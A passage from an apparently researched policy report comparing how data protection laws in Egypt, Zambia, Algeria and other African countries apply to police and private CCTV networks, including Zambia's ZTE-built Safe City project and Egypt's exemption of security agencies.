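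No widely known Nigerian judgment has decided whether police cameras in public places comply with section 37 or the Act. Essien wrote in December 2025 that the courts had not directly considered private security cameras either, and looked to Kenya for guidance. Kenya's data protection authority had awarded two people KSh200,000 in October 2025 because a neighbour's camera had filmed their home. The decision does not bind a Nigerian court, and its reasoning about the boundary of private property would not help someone filmed on a public road.

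Despite proposals for camera rules, the Commission had still not issued a regulation or guideline specifically for cameras as of December 2025, according to Essien, and Nigeria had no clear rules on warning signs, camera angles or how long operators may keep footage. When the House reopened the ZTE inquiry in October 2015, it also resolved that businesses and government offices in Abuja should have to install cameras, Channels Television reported. That would have increased surveillance, but a resolution of one chamber does not have the force of law.

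## Egypt: a law that leaves out the security agencies

Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law, Law 151 of 2020, does not apply to any personal data that the Interior Ministry holds, whatever the ministry does with it. Egyptian police are therefore exempt from the law altogether, whereas Nigerian police must follow the basic principles of their country's data protection law even when fighting crime. The Egyptian law does apply to private operators, such as a café or hotel with a camera, which had until November 2026 to comply.

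### Which bodies and data are outside the law

Article 3 of the law's introductory provisions excludes "personal data held by national security authorities", as translated in *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2026) by the law firm Andersen. The law defines these authorities as the Presidency, the Ministry of Defence, the Ministry of Interior, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority, which investigates corruption in government. A second translation, ACC's *Data Protection Law*, lists the same five. The Ministry of Interior runs the police, so the exclusion covers recordings from police cameras.

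Egypt's exclusion depends on who holds the data. An exemption for a purpose, such as Nigeria's for fighting crime, depends on how the data are used, so the police may have to show that a particular search served that purpose. Even Kenya's exemption, which treats all police work as national security, requires the processing to be necessary. Egypt's Interior Ministry never has to show purpose or necessity, because the law covers none of its data, whether records of drivers who ran a red light or files on a suspected bomber.

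Article 3 also contains an exclusion that resembles a purpose exemption, for data related to "judicial seizure reports, investigations, and court proceedings". If Parliament had adopted this exclusion without also exempting the security authorities, detectives could have kept a murder file confidential while the routine recording of a street remained subject to the law. *Personal Data Protection Law*, a critique by the Egyptian digital rights group Masaar, likewise argued that the security authorities' exemption should have been partial. The international digital rights organisation Access Now, in *Egypt's new data protection law*, considered that exemption the most worrying in the law.

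The security authorities can also exclude data from the law "for other considerations". This phrase must refer to data that someone else holds, since everything the authorities hold is already excluded. The Interior Ministry could therefore exempt a shopping centre's recordings without collecting them. Article 3 does not require it to give reasons, publish the decision or set an end date. A Library of Congress summary (2020) describes the excluded data as those that security authorities "require", which is broader than "held by" but close to what "held by" and "for other considerations" cover together.

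### A café's recording before and after the police copy it

Suppose a café in Cairo has a camera facing the pavement, and it records a woman walking past. As a data controller, the café needs a lawful ground for the recording and must delete it once it has served its declared purpose. The café may also need a licence, because Article 26 of the law provides for the licensing of "visual surveillance systems in public spaces". If it added facial recognition, it would need a licence for sensitive data and the woman's written consent, unless another law expressly permitted the processing.

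A police officer then asks for the recording. Under Article 10, the request must be in writing from an authorised person or be based on a legal instrument. The café must check and keep the supporting documents, and decide within six working days. Its safest ground for agreeing would be an order from an investigating authority or a court, which Article 6 recognises. It must also record the disclosure and its legal basis. These safeguards are useful in principle, but few café owners would insist on them when a police officer asks in person.

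Once the officer has a copy, the same pictures exist in two places under different rules.

| Question under Law 151 | The café's copy | The Interior Ministry's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the holder need a lawful ground to use it? | Yes | No |
| Must the holder delete it when the purpose ends? | Yes | No |
| Can the woman ask to see it? | Yes | No |
| Must the holder report a leak? | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
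| Can she complain to the regulator? | Yes | No |

The police could keep their copy for decades and compare the woman's face with identity card photographs. Egypt's civil registry belongs to the Interior Ministry, so a single institution that the law excludes can control both the photographs and the cameras. Kenya's police would have to get such photographs from a separate bureau.

The woman could still ask the café for its copy, for example to prove that she was nowhere near a protest. But Article 3 also lets a security authority have the regulator order the café to amend, erase or withhold the recording by a set deadline. The article does not prevent the police from using this power on footage of their own misconduct.

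If the café's camera sent a live feed to a command centre, the police would receive the footage immediately and the café would have no individual requests to check. A private company that stored footage for the police could have duties of its own, because the law defines a data holder as anyone who possesses data legally or in fact. The ministry could remove this uncertainty by excluding the data from the law.

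### Late regulations and a regulator with security officials on its board

Law 151 took effect in October 2020, and the government was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months but took five years. The regulations, Decree 816 of 2025, appeared in the official gazette on 1 November 2025 and took effect the next day, according to Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that they were not released to the public until 25 December. Clyde & Co's *Egypt regulatory update on data privacy* (2026) lists camera use among the activities the regulations cover.

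Operators had one year from the date of issue to comply. Clyde & Co gave the deadline as 31 October 2026, while Baker McKenzie and Masaar gave it as 1 November. Masaar's *'Wasl' Newsletter* (2026), published ten days later, also gave 1 November and mentioned no extension. Private camera operators have therefore had fully enforceable duties for only about a month. When the IDS report came out in March 2026, they still had more than seven months to comply.

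The law gives the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Centre, 90 days from receiving a complete application to decide on a licence. Masaar found that the regulations changed this to 90 working days, which adds at least five weeks. If the Centre does not reply in time, the law treats the application as rejected, whereas in Kenya a regulator's silence counts as approval of an impact assessment. Refusal by default protects the public from cameras that nobody has examined, but it is hard on a business that has met every requirement, because breaking the licensing rules carries a fine of between 500,000 and 5 million Egyptian pounds.

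The Centre is operating, and it issued guidelines on consent, privacy notices and licensing alongside the regulations, according to CMS's *Egypt's PDPL*. In November 2026 a delegation spent a week in Brussels meeting European regulators and companies including Apple, Meta and Microsoft, the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 reported. During the visit, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of data protection authorities, admitted the Centre as an observer. No penalty against a camera operator has been widely reported so far, but a month is too short to judge the Centre by its enforcement.

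The make-up of the Centre's board indicates how independent it can be. The communications minister chairs the board and appoints three experts to it. The Defence Ministry, the Interior Ministry, General Intelligence and the Administrative Control Authority nominate one member each. The other three members are the Centre's executive director and two representatives of government technology agencies.

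Board decisions need a two-thirds vote of the members present. When all 11 attend, that means eight votes, so the four security members can together block any decision, including one to suspend a licence. The Interior Ministry thus helps to supervise private camera operators while its own cameras are exempt. The Centre must also tell the security authorities about every data breach that an operator reports, but those authorities need not report their own breaches.

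### The cameras and their suppliers

The IDS researchers' 2025 count of 6,000 smart cameras in Egypt appears to be the number planned for a single city. Reuters' *From creaking Cairo, Egypt plans high-tech leap with new capital* (2021) reported that "at least 6,000 cameras" would monitor every street of the New Administrative Capital, which the government is building about 45 kilometres east of Cairo. If the researchers used this figure, their total omits smart cameras in the rest of the country and may include cameras that had not been installed by 2025.

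The American company Honeywell developed the new capital's system. Context's *CCTV cameras will watch over Egyptians in new high-tech capital*, a January 2023 article from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, quotes a 2019 Honeywell statement. The company said the command centre could monitor crowds and traffic, detect theft, "observe suspicious people or objects" and trigger alarms. The quoted passages do not mention facial recognition. Software can follow a crowd or flag an abandoned bag without identifying anyone, so the statement does not establish that the cameras can identify people.

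Honeywell also said that government officials could watch live feeds, but it did not specify which officials. This matters because Law 151 exempts five security authorities. The state-owned company building the city, Administrative Capital for Urban Development, is not one of them, although the military owns a majority of it. The law could therefore cover footage that the company holds, but it would not cover the same footage on an Interior Ministry server.

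The new capital's systems were worth $31 million, according to a 2018 news report that Afef Abrougui cites in a chapter on Egypt in Roberts and Mare's *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (2025). Abrougui adds that the total contract value is not public. If this sum is part of the $58 million that the IDS researchers traced for Egypt, more than half of that total was for a project with an American supplier. Chinese companies may well have equipped other projects. Biometric Update names Huawei and Hikvision as partners in the 11 countries, but does not link either to a particular Egyptian network. European companies have supplied related technology, and in 2014 the government hired the French company Morpho to produce biometric identity cards.

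Abrougui counts 37 Egyptian smart city projects, 13 of them new cities and 24 existing ones. A "smart city" may offer little more than online bill payment, so the count does not measure how many places have camera networks. The United States supplied cameras for watching Egypt's streets as early as the 1970s. There is no widely published count of the cameras now on Cairo's streets or metro, or of how many the police can view. More is known about temporary measures in Sharm el-Sheikh for the 2022 UN climate summit, where delegates' taxis had cameras that recorded sound and pictures and were connected to a "security observatory".

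### Compulsory cameras in shops and restaurants

According to Abrougui, parliament approved a bill in 2018 that would require shops and restaurants to install cameras, with terrorism as the stated reason. The bill probably became Law 154 of 2019 on public shops. Such a rule gives the police thousands of possible sources of footage that the state did not have to buy, so spending totals like those in the IDS report would not include these cameras.

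A duty to install a camera does not by itself oblige the owner to hand over recordings or provide a live feed. The officer in the café example would still need a written request or a legal instrument. But Article 3 of Law 151 also excludes data processed "pursuant to a legal provision", and a shopkeeper could argue that this covers footage from a compulsory camera. If so, customers would have no data protection rights against the shop either.

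The argument is weak because Article 6 treats a legal obligation as a lawful ground for processing, and there would be little need for that if the law already excluded every legally required use of data. A court could avoid the contradiction by applying the exclusion only where another law regulates the data itself in some detail. Guidance from the Centre on compulsory shop cameras would help, because owners now risk fines if they misinterpret the law.

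### The constitution and the wider security laws

Article 57 of Egypt's 2014 constitution makes private life inviolable. Officials may monitor correspondence, calls and other communications only with a reasoned court order, for a limited time and in cases defined by law. The article does not mention cameras in public places, so someone recorded in the street would have to rely on its general protection of private life. Under Article 92, a law that regulates a right may not restrict its essence. Article 99 makes violations of private life a crime with no time limit for prosecution.

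These guarantees bind the Interior Ministry even though Law 151 does not. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also binds it, and requires surveillance to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. But a person who relies on these protections has to persuade a prosecutor or a court, without a regulator to investigate or a statutory right to see the recording. Abrougui reports that in February 2017 a citizen asked a court to suspend the Interior Ministry's tender for a system to monitor social media. The court dismissed the case for procedural errors.

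Three other laws give the security agencies wider powers:

- Under the counter-terrorism law, Law 94 of 2015, prosecutors may authorise the recording of communications and filming in private premises for renewable periods of up to 30 days.
- The telecommunications law, Law 10 of 2003, requires network operators to provide, at their own expense, the equipment that the armed forces and security agencies need to exercise their legal powers.
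- The cybercrime law, Law 175 of 2018, makes service providers keep users' data for 180 days and give the security authorities technical help on request.

None of these provisions expressly authorises facial recognition in the street. The counter-terrorism law requires investigators to obtain an order before filming inside a suspect's home, but it sets no similar condition for filming people in public. The government would probably have to justify street facial recognition by citing the police's general duty to maintain order.

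The telecoms and cybercrime laws become more important when a city combines its cameras with internet services. In the new capital, lamp posts provide public WiFi, and residents use a single app to pay bills, reach public services and make complaints. If WiFi records showed whose phone was near a lamp post, officials could match them with camera pictures and identify a passer-by without facial recognition. Abrougui writes that the command centre will also collect data from mobile phone trackers, digital checkpoints and gates at public transport stations. It is not publicly known how far officials have combined these sources.

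### The government's reasons and the critics' case

Officials have said the cameras in the new capital will detect crime and improve safety, according to Context. They have also promoted the new cities as a way to relieve traffic and house a growing population. Terrorism was a serious danger when parliament considered the shop cameras. Bombers had killed more than 40 people at two churches on Palm Sunday in 2017, and the army was fighting an Islamic State affiliate in Sinai. That danger is a clearer reason for cameras around churches and other likely targets than for cameras on every street of a new city.

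Officials also promised that Egyptian law and international standards would protect the data. But the country's main data protection law does not apply to footage held by the Interior Ministry. Neither the government nor Honeywell's president for North Africa answered Context's questions about the critics' concerns.

Residents disagreed about the system. Ahmed Ibrahim, a software engineer who had bought a flat in the new capital, told Context that he trusted the government and saw nothing wrong with cameras that catch offenders. Heba Ahmed, who was about to move there, found such systems worrying in countries "with repression problems like Egypt".

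Marwa Fatafta of Access Now told Context that the cameras give the authorities "an unparalleled ability to police public spaces" and to suppress protests. Abrougui connects the cameras to the 2011 uprising, when crowds in Tahrir Square helped force President Hosni Mubarak from office. On this view, President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who led the 2013 military coup, moved the government to a monitored city in the desert partly to prevent another uprising. *The Smart, the Artificial and the Authoritarian* (2026), a policing journal article that reviews policy and legal documents, describes the new capital as a playground for technological oversight of its population.

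The critics have a strong case that the government could misuse the cameras and might want to. The Egyptian authorities have imprisoned many peaceful opponents, and researchers have found spyware on opposition politicians' phones. But the evidence on the cameras comes mostly from plans, company statements and the layout of the city. Abrougui relied on published research, including a 2022 study which concluded that the new capital's technology served "deep control" and not crime prevention. Officials and residents were only beginning to move in when Context reported a few months later, so the study could describe what the system was designed to do but little of its actual use.

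Outsiders still do not know whether the police in the new capital keep a watchlist, how long they store recordings or how many arrests camera alerts have led to. Residents can do little to find out because Law 151 gives them no right to ask the Interior Ministry which recordings of them it holds.

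## Zambia: the Safe City project and the laws of 2021 and 2025

Zambia's data protection law exempts less police work than the laws of Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt. Even when Zambian police process data for national security, they must register with the regulator and assess the risks of large-scale monitoring of public places. The law took effect in April 2021, years after the government ordered a camera network from ZTE but more than a year before it opened the network's command centre.

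### A contract signed, cancelled and revived

In January 2013 the Ministry of Home Affairs signed a $210 million contract with ZTE for the Safe City project, the third phase of a public security network, according to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia cancels $210mn CCTV contract* (2013) reported that the ministry chose ZTE without an open tender. An anti-corruption network of African parliamentarians complained that other companies would have charged less. In September 2013 the home affairs minister, Edgar Lungu, cancelled the contract and referred it to the Anti-Corruption Commission and the Auditor General.

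The ministry reopened the bidding in April 2015, when Lungu was president, and signed with ZTE again in 2016. That October the state-owned China Development Bank lent $178.5 million, exactly 85 per cent of the original price. Construction began in December 2017. The work was still at an early stage in June 2019, according to a parliamentary committee, and ZTE missed its completion date of November 2020.

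Hakainde Hichilema became president in August 2021 and inherited the unfinished network and a debt crisis. His government stopped other digital projects but kept this one because it was 98 per cent complete, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022). The government commissioned the command centre in 2022.

Safe City is separate from Smart Zambia, a Huawei project that built a data centre and expanded the broadband network with loans from a different Chinese bank. Smart Zambia also included surveillance, but Li (2026), in *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects*, found that this part had stalled by 2019–2020 and never spread beyond pilot zones. Officials under Hichilema considered plans to expand smart city surveillance in Lusaka politically risky and financially questionable. Their doubts were mainly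 about money and procurement, and Li reports no similar concern about privacy.

### Why the published costs differ

The 2026 Institute of Development Studies (IDS) report puts Zambia's spending at $210 million, just below Kenya's $219 million. An earlier IDS publication, *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), reported that Zambia, Ghana and Morocco had each spent more than $250 million on Chinese safe city systems. On that figure, Zambia would replace Kenya as third among the 11 countries.

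The 2026 figure matches the price of the ZTE contract, and the older one probably reflects what Zambia borrowed. In 2017 the government took a second loan for the project, $78.6 million from Citibank's UK branch, which brought total borrowing to $257.1 million. The Citibank loan was more than twice the $31.5 million of the contract price that the Chinese loan did not cover. The difference may have covered fees, insurance or extra equipment, or Zambia may not have drawn the whole amount.

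Malakata (2016), in *Zambia secures US$41.5-million loan for CCTV initiative*, reported that the Export-Import Bank of Korea had agreed to finance cameras in Lusaka. Adding that loan to the ZTE contract also gives a total just above $250 million ($251.5 million), but a Korean-financed project does not fit the institute's description of a system from China.

*Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts, Gitahi and colleagues, 2023), the full study behind the 2023 announcement, drew on public sources, including procurement notices, company press releases and media coverage. Such sources often report a contract and its financing separately, so a researcher can easily mistake a loan total for the contract price. The contract price is the better figure for comparing countries, because the IDS report's $470 million for Nigeria is also a contract price. By contract price,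 Kenya does rank third, though only by $9 million.

The headline amount on AidData's page, $210.8 million, adds to the confusion. It is the $178.5 million loan converted to 2021 prices, and its similarity to the contract price is a coincidence.

### The network and the government's case for it

The National Command Centre is at Sikanze Police Camp in Lusaka, and 11 regional centres are in other towns. Lusaka Times reported at the commissioning that ZTE had also built 36 communication towers and installed police radio in 116 districts. Only the districts of Lusaka, Ndola, Kitwe and Livingstone had street cameras. The contract therefore paid for a national radio network as well as the 1,600 smart cameras that the IDS researchers counted, which helps explain why Zambia appears to have spent $131,000 per camera.

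It is uncertain whether the cameras can recognise faces. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026) describes thousands of cameras that "reportedly" have facial and number plate recognition, as in comparable Chinese packages elsewhere. What ZTE sold to other countries is weak evidence of what it installed in Lusaka. The equipment listed at the commissioning included no facial recognition, though it did include an intelligent traffic system, which may well read number plates.

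Five bodies under the home affairs ministry share the command centre: the police, the prison service, the Drug Enforcement Commission, the immigration department and the National Anti-Terrorism Centre. The government mainly argued that Zambia had too few police, with about 25,000 officers for nearly 18 million people, or one for every 720, and that cameras would let them watch more of the cities. The home affairs minister, Jack Mwiimbu, said the system would help the agencies "predict threats". The government also wanted to use it to manage traffic, and said the centre was "not meant to invade the privacy of citizens".

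The staffing argument is reasonable, and it does not depend on terrorism, which the IDS researchers consider a low risk in Zambia. But a force that is short of patrols may see more robberies on camera without being able to reach them in time. The government would need figures on response times or solved cases to support its argument.

The network was in place for the August 2026 general election. No widely published account documents whether or how the police used the cameras during the campaign or the voting.

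### What the police must do even for security work

Zambia's *Data Protection Act, 2021* applies to public bodies as well as companies. Its exemptions for security and for crime waive most of Part IV, which contains the principles and rules for processing data, but the other parts of the Act still apply. Data Protection Africa therefore classes both exemptions as partial.

Under section 19, in Part V, nobody may control or process personal data without registering, and the maximum penalty is five years in prison. The Data Protection Commissioner can exempt a body by declaration, but the police have no automatic exemption. The public can inspect the register for a fee, so a journalist could check whether it lists the police or the home affairs ministry without asking either of them.

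Section 46 of the Act, in Part VIII, requires an impact assessment before any processing that uses new technology and is likely to create a high risk. The Act specifically includes "systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale". Zambia's police cannot avoid this duty by relying on national security, as Kenya's police may be able to, or on crime prevention, as Nigeria's may.

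However, section 46 does not require the police to publish the assessment, send it to the Commissioner or wait for approval. The Commissioner would most likely see it during the annual audit that section 81 requires for each data controller, which either the Commissioner or a licensed auditor carries out.

Several other duties apply to security work. If ZTE handles recordings on behalf of the police, section 52 requires a contract that sets out the purpose and duration of the processing. The police must report a data breach to the Commissioner within 24 hours. They must also keep sensitive data, including biometric data, on servers in Zambia, so they could not store face templates in a supplier's data centre in China. The Act does not make clear whether an engineer abroad may view the data remotely.

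Section 51, the rule on storage, is badly drafted. It requires controllers to keep personal data for as long as they need them "and for a period of at least one year thereafter", unless regulations set another period. Data protection laws normally set a maximum, but this clause sets a minimum. It would require the police to keep pictures of passers-by for at least a year after they stopped needing them. Because section 51 is subject to the rest of the Act, a court could give priority to section 12, which forbids keeping identifiable data longer than necessary.

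People keep their rights to see and correct their data and to object to its use, but section 67 suspends these rights "to the extent necessary" when a controller performs a public task or exercises official authority, which covers almost everything the police do. The police would still have to explain why a particular refusal was necessary, which Egypt's Interior Ministry does not have to do.

### Security or crime: which exemption applies

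Section 39 exempts a controller that processes data "in the interests of national security, defence and public order". Four principles still apply: the controller must collect no more data than necessary, keep them accurate, store them for a limited time and protect them. It does not need a lawful ground for the processing, and it may reuse data for a new purpose. The exemption also removes the special rules on biometric data in section 14, under which the police would have had to show that facial recognition was necessary in the public interest and that they had adequate safeguards.

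Section 40, on crime, lifts the same rules as section 39 but adds conditions. It prohibits processing to prevent, detect or prosecute offences unless a written law authorises the processing and it is both necessary and proportionate to that aim. This is close to the three-part test in human rights law. Police processing that fails these conditions is itself unlawful, rather than merely losing an exemption. The police must also delete the data once the case is over, except for records that belong in a proportionate crime database.

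The police would therefore prefer to rely on section 39, and "public order" is broad enough for them to try. But if "public order" covered ordinary crime, section 40 would have almost no purpose, since the police could always avoid its conditions. A court would have good reason to apply section 39 to the Anti-Terrorism Centre's work and section 40 to a search for a car thief, even when both use the same camera. Neither exemption clearly covers software that only counts vehicles to adjust traffic lights, so Part IV would apply in full if the software collected personal data.

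The main question in a dispute under section 40 would be what counts as the "written law". As in Nigeria, the police could cite their general duty to prevent and detect crime. Opponents could reply that parliament would have had little reason to require authorisation if the police already had it. Opponents have the better argument on facial recognition, but a judge might accept a general duty as enough for ordinary cameras at a bus station.

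Private operators face a different problem because two sections of the Act conflict on consent. Section 13 lets controllers process data without consent on grounds such as legitimate interests, but section 15 prohibits all processing unless the person consents in writing. Section 13 is expressly subject to the rest of the Act, so on a literal reading a shop could not film its own entrance without written consent from everyone filmed. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and the Commissioner could give operators some certainty by issuing guidelines.

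The Act's institutions are weaker than its rules. The Commissioner's office is part of the communications ministry, and the President appoints the Commissioner through the Civil Service Commission. The Act sets no fixed term that would protect a Commissioner who challenged the police. Section 82 lets the minister make regulations that limit rights and obligations where necessary for state security, public safety or the prevention of crime. The minister could use this power to remove the impact assessment duty without asking parliament to amend the Act.

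### A law that arrived between the contract and the launch

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Ministry signs the first ZTE contract |
| October 2016 | China Development Bank agrees to its loan |
| December 2017 | Construction begins |
| 1 April 2021 | Data Protection Act takes effect |
| 14 May 2021 | Government issues rules on registration |
| 2022 | Government commissions the command centre |
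| April 2025 | Parliament enacts two new cyber laws |
| February 2026 | President returns a camera bill to parliament |

According to DataGuidance, the Act took effect on 1 April 2021. It is less clear when the Commissioner's office began work, but enforcement came much later. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), a guide for investors, used the heading "Data Protection Goes Live", and in July 2026 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice still referred to the Commissioner's "first enforcement cycle". For most of the time the network has operated, the police therefore had legal duties but little reason to expect anyone to check whether they met them.

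The Act has no clause exempting systems that the government had already ordered. The duties to register, secure data and report breaches depend on what a controller does now, so they have applied to Safe City since April 2021. The impact assessment, however, must come "prior to the processing", so the ministry should have written one for any camera it switched on after the Act took effect. This probably includes many of the cameras, since ZTE had not finished the network by then, although some may have been running earlier.

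For those older cameras, the Act provides only for a review of an existing assessment when the risk changes, and does not state what should happen if nobody wrote one. The best argument for requiring an assessment would arise if the police added a new kind of processing, for example by connecting the cameras to facial recognition software or an identity register. A Zambian court could also follow the Kenyan judge in the Huduma Namba case, who ruled that beginning before the law did not excuse a project, though that ruling would not bind it.

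The IDS researchers found no assessment in any of the 11 countries. In Zambia, unlike in Algeria, this was probably a breach of data protection law, at least for the later cameras. It would be a weak defence for the ministry to say that section 46 calls for an assessment in a "prescribed manner and form" and that the rules of May 2021 dealt with registration and licensing, because the ministry could have studied the risks without an official form.

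By early December 2026 there was no widely reported impact assessment, audit, penalty or court ruling on the Safe City cameras. The police may have registered, or written an assessment that they never released. A resident could now ask under the Access to Information Act, which Hichilema signed in December 2023. Times of Zambia's *ATI Implementation Historic* (2026) reported in August that the Act had taken effect on 25 June.

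Even a diligent Commissioner would have had limited influence on a nearly finished network. An assessment is most useful before the government signs a contract, when officials can still choose fewer cameras, a different supplier or no system at all. By 2022 the government regarded the project as too far advanced to stop, and it would surely have said the same in response to a critical assessment. A late assessment could still have changed how long the police kept recordings, which of the five agencies could search them and whose faces went on a watchlist. These decisions cost little to change, and the police could make them today.

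### The cyber laws of 2025

Two laws of April 2025 replaced the Cyber Security and Cyber Crimes Act 2021. Bowmans, a law firm, describes the change as an attempt to separate regulation from criminal offences. The *Cyber Security Act, 2025* creates the Zambia Cyber Security Agency and keeps the Central Monitoring and Co-ordination Centre, through which the state carries out authorised interceptions. A law enforcement officer normally needs a judge's order to intercept a suspect's calls or messages.

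Section 37 of that Act prohibits using a communications service or critical information infrastructure to "randomly monitor a communication", except for technical checks. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice suggests that this could apply to AI surveillance, because the Act's definition of monitoring includes viewing and recording. But the ban applies only to monitoring communications, so, like Nigeria's interception rules, it does not cover ordinary street cameras. It would become relevant if the police combined the cameras with a device that collected messages from every phone nearby.

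The Act could also apply to the command centre if the government designated its servers as critical information infrastructure. The operator would then have to carry out cyber audits, report incidents and keep a register of risks. These duties would help keep hackers out of the recordings, but they would not limit what an authorised officer could search for.

The Cyber Crimes Act 2025 gives the police no power to film either. It punishes offences such as computer fraud and spreading false information that damages someone's reputation.

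Critics have focused on communications and free expression. In *Zambia's cybersecurity and cybercrimes laws raise digital rights concerns* (2025), AFEX objected that parliament had passed both laws with few changes despite submissions from CIPESA and Bloggers of Zambia. The Chapter One Foundation and four other organisations had already challenged the 2021 law in the High Court, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Scrutinizing Zambia's New Cyber Law Regime in the Shadow of RightsCon*. Their petition did not cover the street cameras.

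A constitutional challenge to the cameras would be difficult. Article 17 of Zambia's constitution protects people against searches of their person or property and entry into their premises, with exceptions for defence, public safety and public order. A lawyer could argue that scanning a face is a search of the person, but that argument is much harder to make for a camera that only films the pavement. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy more broadly.

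### The camera bill that the president returned

Zambia has come close to passing a law specifically on cameras. On 10 March 2025 the cabinet approved the Closed-Circuit Television Public Protection Bill, which government spokesperson Cornelius Mweetwa presented as an answer to growing concerns about privacy and surveillance, according to Ziligone's *Closed-Circuit Television Public Protection Bill to Go Before Parliament*. *The Closed-Circuit Television Public Protection Bill No. 1 of 2025* would have defined the functions of the command centre, created a committee for it, required licences for cameras and prohibited covert cameras except under specific conditions, according to a summary from ZambiaLII, an online legal library.

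Parliament passed the bill, but Hichilema declined to sign it in early February 2026. Lusaka Times' *HH Declines to Sign CCTV Bill, Citing Privacy Concerns* (2026) reported that he considered it a risk to citizens' privacy and wanted wider consultation. Antonio Mwanza, leader of the opposition Democratic Progressive Party, welcomed the decision. He objected that the bill required no court authorisation, left the rules on storing and sharing footage unclear and gave its oversight bodies no real independence, according to Lusaka Times' *Antonio Mwanza Commends Hichilema for Returning CCTV Bill to Parliament* (2026).

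These were serious faults, but after the bill was returned, the police kept the whole camera network without the bill's licensing rules, committee or limits on covert filming. They also lacked the clearest "written law" they could have cited under section 40 of the Data Protection Act. A statute as broad as Mwanza described would have formally met the authorisation requirement and made the cameras harder to challenge, although the police would still have had to show necessity and proportionality.

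A better bill could also have provided the legislative act that the Malabo Convention normally requires for police data processing. The Commissioner would have to advise on the act before it is passed, and parliament could ask for that advice when it next considers the cameras.

*LCC Attends CCTV Public Protection Bill Meeting* (Sinjela, 2026) reports that the National Assembly's committee on national security heard from Lusaka City Council and other interested bodies about the bill in March 2026. No camera law had been widely reported by early December. Voters elected a new National Assembly in August, so the government will probably have to introduce the bill again.

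The cabinet agreed in principle on 24 April 2025 to replace the Data Protection Act with a law that also covers AI and data analytics, according to Zambia Monitor's *Cabinet approves repeal of data protection Act to broaden legal framework*. The government had not presented the bill to parliament by July 2026. Its drafters could correct the clauses on consent and storage, and require an assessment of cameras that were already running when the duty to assess began. They could also weaken the law by extending its exemptions to cover registration and impact assessments, as Kenya's law already does for national security.

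## The law in the seven other countries studied

Six of the seven countries have a general data protection law and, unlike Egypt's, none of these laws exempts the police entirely. Mozambique had no such law as of 2025, although its constitution restricts how public bodies share personal data. The table lists the main rules.

| Country | Main law and latest change | Treatment of national security | Rules for public cameras | Regulator |
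|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Law 18-07 of 2018, amended in July 2025 | Data relating to national defence and security are outside the law | 2015 decree on the national camera system | National authority attached to the presidency |
| Mauritius | Data Protection Act 2017 | The Prime Minister can lift any provision | Code of practice for police cameras | Data Protection Office, independent by statute |
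| Mozambique | No general law as of 2025; a 2017 law on electronic transactions has some rules | No general exemption, because there is no general law | No dedicated law known | No data protection authority |
| Rwanda | Law 058/2021 | Apparently no general exemption | No dedicated statute known | National Cyber Security Authority |
| Senegal | Law 2008-12 | Covered, with special procedures | Declaration to the regulator or authorisation by it | Commission with members from several institutions |
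| Uganda | Data Protection and Privacy Act 2019, with regulations of 2021 | Exceptions to the rules on consent, reuse and storage | No dedicated law known | Office within the government's IT agency |
| Zimbabwe | Cyber and Data Protection Act 2021, with licensing regulations of 2024 | Exceptions to particular rules | No dedicated law known | Telecoms regulator |

### Algeria brings police data under the law

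Until 2025, Algeria's data protection law, *القانون 18-07* (2018), did not apply to data that the authorities collected to prevent or prosecute crime. An amending law of 24 July 2025 repealed this exclusion and added detailed rules for the police, courts and prisons. Police cameras used against ordinary crime are now subject to data protection law in Algeria, but not in Egypt.

Under the new rules, police who process data to prevent or investigate crime must:

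- study the impact beforehand if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights
- consult the data protection authority before creating a new file if the study shows a high risk that they have not reduced, or if the technology itself creates one
- distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted offenders, victims and witnesses
- keep an automatic log showing when and why someone consulted the data and, as far as possible, who it was
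- report a data breach to the authority within five days

The log could be especially useful for cameras, because it should show if an officer searched the recordings for a former partner or a journalist, and the authority can demand to see it. The rule on categories suits street cameras less well, because most people they record are not suspects, offenders, victims or witnesses. These four categories are only examples, so the rule does not forbid recording passers-by. But the police must still follow the law's general principles, which require them to collect no more data than they need and to stop keeping identifiable data once they have achieved their purpose.

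Connecting the cameras to the identity register would probably need the authority's permission, because Article 19 requires it when public bodies link files that they keep for different purposes. The authority has two months to decide and can extend the period once. If it does not reply in time, the request counts as refused, unlike in Kenya. The 2025 rules do not expressly remove the Article 19 requirement, though the police could argue that only those rules apply to them.

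The 2025 amendments defined biometric data but did not add them to the list of sensitive data, which the law generally prohibits anyone from processing. The prohibition therefore does not cover the face templates used in facial recognition. According to Gide, the authority has partly filled this gap in workplaces by requiring employers to get its authorisation for biometric attendance systems.

#### What still counts as national security

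Article 6 still excludes data "relating to" national defence and security. It does not require the exclusion to be necessary or specify who decides whether it applies. The Algerian police force is officially called the General Directorate of National Security, but that name does not make ordinary crimes such as pickpocketing national security matters. If the exclusion covered all police work, the rules that parliament added for the police in 2025 would have almost no effect. The gendarmerie, which polices much of the countryside, could make a somewhat stronger case for being excluded because it belongs to the defence ministry.

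Even where the law applies, the police can restrict people's rights in order to protect public or national security. Algeria requires restrictions to be necessary and proportionate, and the police must normally explain in writing why they refused a request. They may decline to confirm that they hold any data if doing so would defeat the restriction's purpose. The person can then ask the authority to check on their behalf, but may learn only that the check was done.

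#### The cameras and the regulator

In July 2026 the police opened a surveillance centre with 387 cameras in the province of Boumerdès (Saada, 2026). Its stated aims included preventing crime, so the 2025 rules should apply to it. No impact study or opinion from the authority is publicly known, though the police do not have to publish either.

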